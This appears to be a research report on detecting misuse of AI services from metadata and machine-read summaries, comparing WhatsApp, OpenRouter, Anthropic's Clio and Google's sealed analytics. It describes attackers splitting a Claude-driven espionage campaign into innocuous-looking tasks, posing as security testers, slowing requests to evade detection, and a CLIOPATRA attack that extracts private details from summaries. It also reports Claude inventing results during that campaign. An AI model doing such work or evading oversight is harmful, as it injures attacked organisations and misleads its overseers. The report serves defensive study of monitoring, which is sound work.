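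It can also fail when an innocent cause affects only one group. In August 2015, a water company in North West England found traces of *Cryptosporidium* and told about 300,000 households to boil their water. Local and national media covered the story heavily. In the two affected areas, visits to family doctors rose by 24.8% for gastroenteritis and 28.5% for diarrhoea, but they did not rise significantly in neighbouring areas. Yet *The potential impact of media reporting in syndromic surveillance* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) reports that investigators could not link any laboratory-confirmed case to the water. The publicity had probably led people to see a doctor about symptoms they would otherwise have treated at home.

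### What 100 trillion tokens can show

OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests to more than 300 AI models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses its records, which covered more than 100 trillion tokens over about two years. The researchers had no access to prompts or responses, so they worked with times, models, token counts, billing locations and tool use, much as an overseer who cannot see content would.

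| Finding | Change | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt | From about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 | Metadata |
| Average response | From about 150 tokens to 400 | Metadata |
| Share of tokens handled by reasoning models | From almost none in early 2025 to more than half | Metadata |
| Asia's share of spending | From about 13% to 31% | Metadata |
| Programming's share of tokens | From about 11% in early 2025 to more than half | Sample of content |
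| English share of tokens | 83% over the whole dataset | Language of the prompts |

The first two rows show how quickly a baseline can go out of date. A rule from early 2024 that flagged prompts of four times the average length would have flagged the average prompt by late 2025.

Much of the variation had commercial causes. Use of open-weight models rose sharply when developers released new ones, and part of the increase lasted. People used xAI's models mostly for programming until late November 2025, when some consumer apps offered one of them free and the mix of subjects suddenly broadened. Some groups of DeepSeek users left and came back months later. A company that saw only its own model's traffic could mistake the returning accounts for dormant accounts that a thief had taken over.

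To find out what people were using the models for, OpenRouter had to process content. A program sorted about 0.25% of prompts by subject, using up to the first 1,000 characters of each. It covered only customers who had agreed to it in return for a discount, so anyone who wanted to hide their use could avoid it by paying full price.

Aubakirova and colleagues did not set out to distinguish misuse from ordinary use, and nothing in their study would do so. Their categories include programming, roleplay and translation, but not fraud or hacking. Malware would presumably count as programming. In Sysdig's cases, thieves used stolen access mostly for roleplay, which would have blended in with the roleplay that made up about half of all open-weight use. A new activity might fit no category, and the study leaves the "Others" group out of most of its analyses. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge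 that a fixed list of subjects limits how well they can classify new behaviour.

The study also added up most of its figures by week, partly to smooth out brief spikes. That makes sense for studying long-term trends, but it hides spikes that an overseer would want to see. If an account's traffic runs at ten times its normal rate for three hours, the weekly total rises by only 16%.

### An espionage campaign at machine speed

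In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days it traced the activity to a group it believes with high confidence was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

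Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

The evidence for this autonomy came largely from metadata. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected the figure the next day. The company also noted that far more data went into Claude than came out as text, which it took as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

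That last sign would hardly help find such a campaign in the first place. OpenRouter's average request in late 2025 had about 15 times as many tokens in the prompt as in the response, and programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens. An engineer who asks an agent to search a large codebase for a bug also puts in a lot of text and gets little back.

How Anthropic first noticed the campaign is less clear. Its report says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", which could mean a high volume of requests, a long series of warnings from programs that read the prompts, or both. Anthropic responded in part by improving its classifiers for cyberattacks, so content probably contributed to the detection.

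Only content could establish which organisations the operators were attacking, what they took, and that they had posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. It also showed that Claude had sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. Even content was misleading in small pieces, because the operators had divided the attack into tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that each looked legitimate on their own.

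### Is speed still suspicious?

Several requests per second was a striking rate for one operator in 2025. It is probably much weaker evidence of misuse now that many honest customers leave agents running for hours. This is an inference, since OpenRouter's figures are a year old and don't include request rates for individual accounts. But they showed that a growing share of tokens came from requests in which a model called a tool, and Aubakirova and colleagues described the typical request as one step in an agent-like loop.

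A high request rate would be a weaker sign of misuse if more innocent accounts used agents. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and 90% of automated attacks and 1% of innocent accounts send more than one request per second for an hour. By Bayes' rule, 0.9% of the fast accounts would be malicious, as in the earlier example of 100 million accounts. If agents become so common that 30% of innocent accounts send requests that fast, the share falls to 0.03%.

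Attackers can also slow down. An agent that sends one request every ten seconds would never exceed a limit of one per second, but it still makes 8,640 requests a day, far more than a human hacker could manage.

Request speed is still a useful signal where agents are unusual. If a personal account that has only been used for a few chats a day sends thousands of requests in an hour, that can suggest misuse, although the owner may just have started using a coding agent. Once other evidence has shown that someone is using an account to carry out an attack, the speed of its requests can also help show how much of the work the model is doing by itself.

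### Deciding where to look

England's public health agency has a formal procedure for unexplained spikes. Its computers check more than 12,000 series of daily counts and raise about 100 alarms a day. An analyst scores each alarm on how large it is, whether it repeats a recent one, whether it goes against the national trend, and whether the same pattern appears in other data sources. If the score is high enough, a senior epidemiologist usually looks at the season, the location, the patients' ages and how ill they are.

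Between August 2013 and October 2015 the system raised 67,505 alarms. The epidemiologists issued an alert for 62 of them, about one in 1,000, and decided to keep watching another 380. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019) report these figures in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*. They also trained programs to imitate the epidemiologists' decisions, and the one they recommended picked out 32 of the 62 alerts. Lake and colleagues concluded that the epidemiologists were using information that wasn't in the records, such as their awareness of wider threats.

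The agency accepts so many false alarms because each one requires only a short check. An AI provider could treat a spike in usage the same way. An analyst would first look for an ordinary cause, such as a release, a price cut or a rival's outage. If none fitted, the analyst could narrow the search by checking whether the increase was concentrated in one country, one model or one type of client software, and whether it came from new accounts or old ones.

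Someone would then have to find out what the accounts were doing. A provider can ask the customers, wait for a victim to report it, or examine the content, as Anthropic's Clio does when it groups conversations by subject to find patterns nobody has described. In the espionage case, an overseer with only metadata might have noticed some unusually busy accounts, but would have needed the prompts, or a call from one of the 30 organisations, to learn that the accounts were being used to break into computers.

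## What have encrypted messaging services learned about abuse they cannot read?

Encrypted messaging is probably the longest large-scale trial of overseeing a service without seeing its content. Meta's WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption by default in 2016. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. WhatsApp delivers the messages through its servers and can see how often an account sends them, but it can't read them.

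WhatsApp can't read its users' messages because it doesn't have the keys to decrypt them, while an AI provider that doesn't examine prompts for misuse is following a policy. An abuse team that has only metadata faces much the same task in both cases.

### How WhatsApp looks for abuse

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes a system that checks accounts when they register, while they send messages, and after other users complain. Software makes most decisions, and analysts handle unusual cases.

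Every account needs a phone number. One SIM card is easy to buy, but thousands are harder to get, and some countries ask buyers for identification. When someone registers, a program checks the number, IP address and mobile carrier, and whether anyone has recently abused a similar number or the same network. About 20% of bans happened at this stage, before the account had sent any messages.

Once an account is active, WhatsApp monitors how fast it sends messages. An account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, is almost certainly abusive, and WhatsApp bans it immediately. A subtler sign is the absence of the "typing" notice that normally appears at the top of a chat. Some spammers' software can't produce this notice, so an account that keeps sending messages without it may be automated.

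Some innocent people look like spammers. A new account that writes to dozens of people who don't have its number might be starting a spam campaign, or its owner might be telling friends about a new phone number. In such cases WhatsApp also considers how suspicious the registration was.

The last check depends on the recipients. When a message arrives from an unknown number, WhatsApp shows buttons to report or block the sender. People can misuse these buttons, for example by organising a group to report someone they want off the service. WhatsApp therefore gives more weight to a report about the first message from a stranger. If the reported person didn't start the conversation, WhatsApp looks for signs that the people reporting them are working together.

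Reports also improve the earlier checks. A program sorts them by the sender's apparent motive, such as selling something or spreading false information, and WhatsApp uses the results to train its detectors. If WhatsApp used to catch one kind of spammer after 50 messages, it can then catch the next one sooner, perhaps at registration. Google Flu Trends needed official reports to correct its estimates, and WhatsApp gets a similar correction from its users every day. However, WhatsApp trains its programs to predict which accounts it is likely to ban, so they may also repeat its past mistakes.

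### What the ban figures measure

In the three months before February 2019, WhatsApp banned more than two million accounts a month. By 2021 it was banning an average of about eight million a month worldwide, according to Editorji's *WhatsApp says it banned over 2.2 million Indian accounts in September* (2021), and more than 95% of bans were for automated or bulk messaging.

More recent figures cover only India, where WhatsApp publishes monthly reports under the country's 2021 internet rules. The table uses figures for January 2025 from Inc42's *WhatsApp Bans 99.7 Lakh Accounts In India* (2025), for June 2025 from Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Bans Over 98 Lakh Accounts In India In June* (2025), and for April 2026 from Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies* (2026).

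| Period | Area | Bans per month | Share of bans that came before a user report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months to February 2019 | World | Over 2 million | Over 75% (no *recent* report) |
| January 2025 | India | 9.97 million | 13% |
| June 2025 | India | 9.8 million | 20% |
| April 2026 | India | 5.47 million | 25% |

WhatsApp's ban counts leave out the abusive accounts it missed, so they can't show what share of abusive accounts it caught. In a month when WhatsApp banned two million accounts, it caught 80% of the abusive ones if there were 2.5 million in total, but only 10% if there were 20 million, and its figures are consistent with either total.

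The count is also of accounts, not people, so one spammer who registers ten replacement accounts and loses them all adds ten bans. The fall in bans in India between 2025 and 2026 could mean that spammers gave up, that they learned to keep accounts for longer, or that WhatsApp became more cautious about banning accounts.

The last column suggests that user reports are more important than the 2019 figures implied. Republic World presents the 1.35 million early bans in April 2026 as evidence that proactive enforcement has become central, but they were only a quarter of the total. Users had presumably already complained about most of the other accounts. The comparison with 2019 is rough because the figures are worded differently and cover different areas. Some complaints may also arrive just before the metadata would have triggered a ban anyway.

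WhatsApp can sometimes act before anyone has received a message. In the first half of 2025 it banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). Meta says it caught accounts before the centres could use them, but doesn't explain how it linked the accounts to the centres.

### What other services find useful

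Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, asked online services how they detect abuse. Between April and June 2021, the survey went to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations. The results cover 13 people from 11 organisations, whose services ranged from Lobsters, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, to WhatsApp, with two billion.

Pfefferkorn calls a technique "content-dependent" if it requires the provider to be able to open users' files and messages whenever it wants, as automated scanning does. Techniques that work without that ability, such as metadata analysis, are "content-oblivious". User reports also count as content-oblivious because someone else brings the abuse to the provider's attention.

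This classification makes sense for Pfefferkorn's main concern, which was whether a technique still works when messages are encrypted. But a report usually shows the provider the offending message, so a service that relies on reports does see some content. Every day, WhatsApp reads messages that recipients have chosen to report.

Nine of the 13 respondents said their service used metadata to fight abuse. All nine used it against spam and bots, five against harassment, two against hate speech, and one against self-harm. Pfefferkorn also asked all 13 which of three techniques they found most useful for each kind of abuse:

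| Kind of abuse | Automated scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| False information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |

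The rows don't add up to 13 because some respondents didn't know or didn't answer. Metadata never came first on its own, and it did best against spam, bots and false information, which often involve many similar messages or many accounts.

Pfefferkorn did not ask why scanning did so well against child abuse imagery, but there are some likely reasons. The same pictures circulate for years, so a service can reduce each upload to a hash and compare it with a database of known images. *SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer's 2023 review of research on moderating encrypted services, describes this as still the best practice for such imagery. A match needs little interpretation, because the picture is illegal whoever sends it. Some recipients also want the pictures and won't report them. But hash matching can't find new images, and a service can't apply it directly to messages it can't decrypt.

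Other abuse depends more on context. A clip of a terrorist's speech may be propaganda in one message and part of a news report in another. The target of harassment usually knows the context and has a good reason to complain.

User reports are an imperfect measure of abuse. Pfefferkorn cites a Twitter trial in which only about 10% of reports of false information were actionable, compared with 20 to 30% of reports in other areas. Victims may also not report abuse. In a survey of minors by the child-safety organisation Thorn, most were confident that they knew how to use reporting tools, but fewer than half had used them to report a potentially harmful encounter.

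The survey is small and records opinions rather than measured results. Pfefferkorn found most respondents through professional and personal contacts, and the questionnaire did not define "most useful". Some other companies have reported a much larger role for automation. Pinterest, for example, said automated systems were responsible for about two-thirds of the posts it removed for hate speech in late 2020. The survey is therefore better evidence of what abuse teams rely on than of how much abuse each technique finds.

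### What carries over to AI

WhatsApp's registration checks should carry over fairly well to AI providers, since they also see network addresses and often phone numbers or payment cards. Its checks for automation are less useful. WhatsApp forbids automated messaging, so signs of automation are evidence of a violation, but AI companies sell API access for programs to use.

WhatsApp can also defeat spammers without catching all of them. Suppose a SIM card costs a spammer $1 and each message earns an average of one cent. The spammer needs 100 messages to break even. If WhatsApp usually bans the account after 50, the spammer loses 50 cents on most cards and may stop. Bans may not deter someone who wants an AI model's help with a poison, because that person may need only one good answer and could get it before the provider closes the account.

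Each spam message also reaches someone who can complain. If 2% of recipients report spam and each decides independently, the chance of at least one report after n messages is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% after 50 messages and 98% after 200. No other person receives the questions when the person asking about poison sends them to an AI, so the chance of a recipient reporting them stays at zero however many they send.

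AI misuse varies a great deal in both respects:

| Misuse of an AI model | Does it need volume? | Who could report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Yes | Rarely anyone outside the provider |
| Use of a stolen key | Usually, if the thief resells access | The key's owner |
| Writing scam messages | Not always | The recipient, usually to another company |
| Writing malware | No | The victim, who may not know that a model wrote it |
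| Help with a weapon | No | Probably nobody before an attack |

A request for help with a weapon is more like the trade in child abuse imagery than like spam, because no one involved is likely to report it. No respondent in Pfefferkorn's survey named metadata as their first choice against that imagery. Requests for help with a weapon are also harder to match against a database than images are, because people can phrase the same question in more ways than any database could list.

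Meta can sometimes ask the potential victim for help. When a Messenger chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, the app warns the user and offers to have an AI system review recent messages, according to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). WhatsApp now uses "behavioral signals" to warn people when a request to link their account to another device looks suspicious. An AI provider can likewise check with the owner of a stolen key, but a user suspected of making a weapon is unlikely to let the provider read the conversation.

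A scam victim's complaint can end up at the wrong company. In 2025 WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI disrupted a scam operation that they linked to a centre in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write an opening text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat, then moved the target to Telegram and offered payment for liking TikTok videos. They showed the target their supposed earnings, then asked for a deposit into a cryptocurrency account. Meta says scammers move people between services so that each company sees only part of the scheme.

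A victim might have reported the scam to WhatsApp or Telegram but had no reason to contact OpenAI. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) seems to describe the same scam. It reports that the accounts generated short job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole, which WhatsApp could not have learned from its own metadata.

WhatsApp limits group sizes and how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. These limits slow the spread of harmful messages, even those WhatsApp never detects. The nearest equivalent for AI is a cap on requests, which would slow a distillation campaign but make no difference to someone with one dangerous question.

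### Appeals with no messages to check

People whom WhatsApp bans by mistake can appeal, and its staff may ask them for more information. Suppose someone messages 60 friends from a new number, and an automated system bans the account for spam. A reviewer who could read the messages would see the mistake in seconds, but WhatsApp doesn't have them, so the reviewer sees the same burst of activity that led to the ban.

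The user may not know what to rebut either. On 3 August 2026, WhatsApp put some accounts under review and blocked all their features. It told the users that it was checking their "account activity and device info" and would usually give a result within 24 hours, according to The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026). One user who depended on WhatsApp for work said the account had stopped working without warning. The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson admitting that "sometimes we get this wrong". WhatsApp did not say what had triggered the reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026).

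Few ban appeals appear to succeed in the Indian reports. In June 2025, WhatsApp received 16,069 ban appeals and acted on 756 accounts as a result, or 4.7%, according to NDTV. "Action" can mean banning or restoring an account, but after a ban appeal it presumably means restoring it. In April 2026, WhatsApp received 9,421 ban appeals and acted on 486 accounts across all types of complaint, so at most about 5% of the appeals can have succeeded.

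The 756 accounts were fewer than one in 10,000 of that month's bans, but this doesn't show that nearly all the bans were correct. Many innocent people may have bought a new SIM card instead of appealing, and the figures may also leave out appeals made inside the app. Since the reviewers couldn't read the messages, they may have rejected some innocent people's appeals for lack of evidence.

The success rate also seems to depend on how WhatsApp handles complaints. Outlook Business' *Whatsapp Bans 14.26 Lakh Indian Accounts In February* describes an early report for that month, when WhatsApp acted on 21 accounts after receiving 335 complaints of all kinds. In a later October, according to Eastern Mirror, it acted on only 12 accounts after 9,063 complaints. In June 2025, it acted on 1,001 after 23,596. The accuracy of the bans is unlikely to have changed that much. Indian users can also take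 a complaint to a government-backed appeals committee, but the committee sent WhatsApp only 25 orders in April 2026.

A business that loses its AI account because of metadata might be able to offer better evidence. If it has kept its prompts and responses, it can show them to the provider, which can compare them with its own records of when each request arrived and how many tokens it used. The comparison would reveal any missing conversations. However, a dishonest customer could still invent harmless text of the right length, and an honest one that had deleted its logs for privacy would have nothing to show.

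## What is gained when a machine reads the content and people see only statistics?

WhatsApp's reviewers can't open a message even when it would quickly settle a case. An AI company that holds its users' conversations can have programs process them and show its staff only counts and short descriptions of large groups of conversations. This is a form of privacy-preserving telemetry, but it isn't content-blind, because a machine reads every conversation in the sample. The privacy depends on how little of that content reaches people.

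### How Clio sorts conversations

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a sample of conversations with Claude into a map of what people use the model for:

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one fact about a conversation. A simple program can count the number of turns, but a language model has to read the conversation to say what the user wanted. The model answers in a sentence or two and has instructions to leave out personal details.
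2. **Embed.** Another model turns each answer into numbers, with similar numbers for similar requests.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centre points among the answers and assigns each answer to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. **Summarise.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without personal details. It also arranges the clusters under broader headings.
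5. **Drop small clusters.** The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. **Audit.** A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

In one example from a public dataset, a user wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The conversation ended up in a cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". An analyst would see that title and the cluster's size, but not the caption or the business.

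Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so money is not the main obstacle to doing this on a large scale.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84% correctly. Some of those topics overlapped, and Claude's reluctance to write harmful examples may have made the test conversations worse. People also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% accurate. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations that covered several topics, where the summary tended to keep the most harmful request and omit others. This is useful to a team looking for abuse, but it would make harmful requests look more common than they are.

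To test privacy, researchers had a model rate 5,000 real conversations on whether they could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. About 10% could. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the model found no identifying information in the cluster descriptions. The model's ratings were right on 98% of a separate test set, into which the researchers had inserted invented names, addresses and financial details.

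### Campaigns that single conversations hide

Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and closed them.

In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for one such violation, but it closed these because they were coordinated. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from a few accounts and exposed people reselling access to Claude.

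SynchroTrap could link accounts only if they shared something like an address and a schedule. Clio can link accounts that share a purpose, even if their owner has given each one its own address and card. It also groups requests by meaning, so several of these campaigns stood out even though a program that searched for matching text would have missed them. But Tamkin and colleagues describe the cases only in outline, without saying how many accounts each one involved or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent.

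Reading content also helps with misuse that nobody predicted. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this feature. Anthropic used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, it also ran Clio on conversations about politics. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules forbid, rather than elaborate disinformation.

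The abuse team uses a version of Clio with weaker privacy protections. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and that staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees see these results, and some of them can open conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. So the people who close accounts, unlike Anthropic's researchers, can see more than statistics, though internal rules limit their access.

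Clio's safety runs cover consumer accounts and some API traffic but exclude certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention, so they can't detect misuse campaigns among those customers.

### Checking the classifiers

Anthropic also has classifiers that flag individual conversations. To test them, the researchers took a random sample of 500,000 conversations and had Claude rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The clusters where they disagreed pointed to probable mistakes:

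| Subject of the cluster | What the classifiers did | Probable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CVs and job applications | Often flagged them | False alarm |
| Programming questions related to security | Often flagged them | False alarm |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged them | False alarm |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often failed to flag them | Miss |
| An "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% | Some misses |
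| "Unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% | Many misses |

The false alarms about CVs may have come from their personal details, which can look like an attempt to track someone. Once engineers know that, they can correct the classifier for a whole group of honest users instead of waiting for appeals.

The comparison treats Claude's ratings as the truth. They agreed fairly well with human ratings in a test on 200 conversations, but if Claude and the classifiers both overlook some kind of misuse, the comparison won't reveal it. Still, it offers a way to correct the classifiers that oversight without access to content lacks.

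### From internal tool to outside research

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". In 2026 the company let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, use the tool to design their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts.

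Some clusters described violations of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic passed the aggregated data on these clusters to its Safeguards team and shared most of the clusters with the researchers. It withheld or edited less than 5% of the material in each study, mainly descriptions of how users had got around the safeguards. Outsiders could therefore learn something about misuse without seeing anyone's conversation, though Anthropic decided which descriptions they saw.

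The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic.

Harm is especially easy to overstate. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data can produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is. It also notes that the 2024 accuracy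 tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about people's feelings or the model's behaviour. Investigators can use a cluster as a lead, but regulators could be badly wrong if they treated its size as a crime statistic.

### Counting what people do with ChatGPT

OpenAI's best-known study of this kind, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), instead examined what people used the service for and what economic value it had. After a separate program removed personal details, language models sorted messages by subject and by whether they concerned work. No member of the research team saw the messages. A summary from Harvard puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million.

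Nearly 80% of conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%, and programming was a relatively small share. On OpenRouter, programming accounted for more than half of all tokens by late 2025. The two studies count different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an overseer can't use another service's baseline.

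The study was not designed to find misuse. A phishing email and a letter to a landlord could both count as writing, and a question about poisons could count as seeking information. As on OpenRouter, the fixed list also had no label for a new activity, whereas Clio could give it its own cluster. But fixed labels make it easier to compare months.

According to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers could also study groups of users, but only through a secure system that ran approved queries and returned results for at least 100 people. Such results can be used to compare large populations but are far too coarse to identify an offender.

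### What an attacker recovered from the summaries

Clio's privacy tests measured how often personal details leaked by accident. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested deliberate attempts to extract them. They built a local copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 public chats mixed with artificial medical ones. The attacker could add chats and read the resulting descriptions, but couldn't see anyone else's chats.

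The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn which of 47 diseases the target had mentioned. Someone who guessed from those three facts alone was right 22% of the time. The table shows how much the summaries added, depending on which company's models ran the copy of Clio. The last column comes from a cautious version of the attack that answered only when a summary revealed a disease.

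| Models running Clio | Disease correctly identified | Cautious attacker gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% |

The cautious attacker gave only one wrong answer, which was with Qwen. Clio's prompts were written for Claude, which may be why Claude leaked least.

Larger samples gave much better protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Claude ran the system, the cautious version of the attack recovered the disease from 26% of the target chats in a sample of 1,000, 8% in a sample of 10,000, and 2% in a sample of 100,000. The attacker could still be certain about the two people out of 100 who made up that 2%.

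When Annamalai and colleagues gave the final audit's model 163 cluster descriptions from which they had recovered a disease, it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the best possible score, on the grounds that an age, a gender and a medical condition are common facts. Together, though, these facts can point to one person whom the attacker already knows something about. The audit had done well in Anthropic's own tests because names and addresses are much easier to recognise as private.

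These results suggest that combined safeguards can protect less than their separate failure rates imply. If three safeguards each miss one leak in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one leak in 1,000 gets past all three. But an attacker can look for a method that defeats all three at once, and then three safeguards are little better than one. A formal guarantee such as differential privacy doesn't depend on anticipating the attacker's method. The attack was much less reliable against Urania, a similar system with differential privacy, although Urania's descriptions were also less useful.

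Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic hired a team at Imperial College London to attack the data it was about to publish. With two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, the team linked one cluster to a popular open-source program but didn't identify any users. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

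The Imperial test doesn't resolve the question, because the team worked from finished data and did not plant conversations beforehand. Anthropic considers planting possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know the research question or the dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know both, and that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations.

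If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker can compensate by sending 1,000 times as many. This is plausible, since distillation campaigns have involved many millions of exchanges. But the attacker can't raise the 1 in 1,000 chance that the target's own conversation is sampled, so random sampling strongly protects a specific person. The protection would be weaker if the attacker didn't care whose secrets came out, or if the study covered only a narrow subject such as medical questions.

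### Google's sealed computers

With Clio, users have to trust Anthropic to follow its own procedures. Google has tried to build a system in which its staff can't read the data. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are areas of a computer whose memory the operator can't inspect. The hardware can produce a signed fingerprint of the program running inside, so others can check which program it is.

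Google uses the design in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. According to Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, it works like this:

1. The phone of a user who has opted in encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it.
2. A key service, itself in a sealed environment, releases the decryption key only to those programs.
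3. Inside another sealed environment, a small language model called Gemma assigns the transcript to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
4. A program adds up the categories and applies differential privacy, with an epsilon of 1 in the published example.
5. Google's analysts receive the noisy totals and nothing else.

An analyst can change the question that Gemma answers, even to try to single out a particular user, and the noise will still hide the answer. Google has published the code, and a public log lists the approved programs, so outsiders can read the code and check that phones send data only to it.

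Users must still trust several parties. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AMD, which makes the chip, isn't working with Google to get around the chip's protections. The design doesn't yet protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a program runs or which parts of memory it uses. Publishing the code protects users only if someone competent reads it. Users also have to trust the software on their phone, which has the transcript before it is encrypted.

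The guarantee also applies to each upload separately. Someone who contributes many recordings therefore gets weaker protection overall, unless Google arranges the uploads so that each one covers everything a user contributes in a set period.

Side channels are a practical worry, and Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly discover new ones. They propose another layer of encryption that lets a server add up figures from many phones without decrypting any single phone's figure. This removes the need to rely on the chip alone, but it works for sums, and a language model on the server can't classify a transcript that stays encrypted. The phone would have to classify it instead.

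Scale is another limit. In 2026 Google's working systems still ran a small version of Gemma on ordinary processors and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch, according to slides by Tandon (2026). That is enough for a survey of Recorder but far fewer than the billions of messages ChatGPT handles each day.

An abuse team could use a system like Google's to learn whether requests about forged documents, for example, were becoming more common, but not who had sent them. Anthropic can close a spam network because it can trace the results of its safety runs to accounts, which Google designed its system to prevent.

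### Whom a minimum group size protects

A minimum cluster size hides small clusters from analysts, which protects someone whose conversation is unlike anyone else's but also hides rare misuse. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations, as Anthropic's pilot did, and sorts each kind of misuse perfectly into its own cluster. The table shows which kinds an analyst would see on average with a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster and with a minimum of 500.

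| How common the misuse is | Expected conversations in the sample | Visible with a minimum of 50? | Visible with a minimum of 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 to 1 | 25 | No | No |
| 100,000 to 1 | 2.5 | No | No |

If one in 100,000 conversations involved misuse, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 1,000 cases a day. Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters instead of dropping them, but the merged cluster's label may then describe something other than the misuse.

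Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster hides a lone offender but leaves a large campaign visible. If one person asks 5,000 questions about making a poison, the system discards the cluster because it has only one account. If a spammer spreads 5,000 requests over 1,000 fake accounts, the system keeps the cluster.

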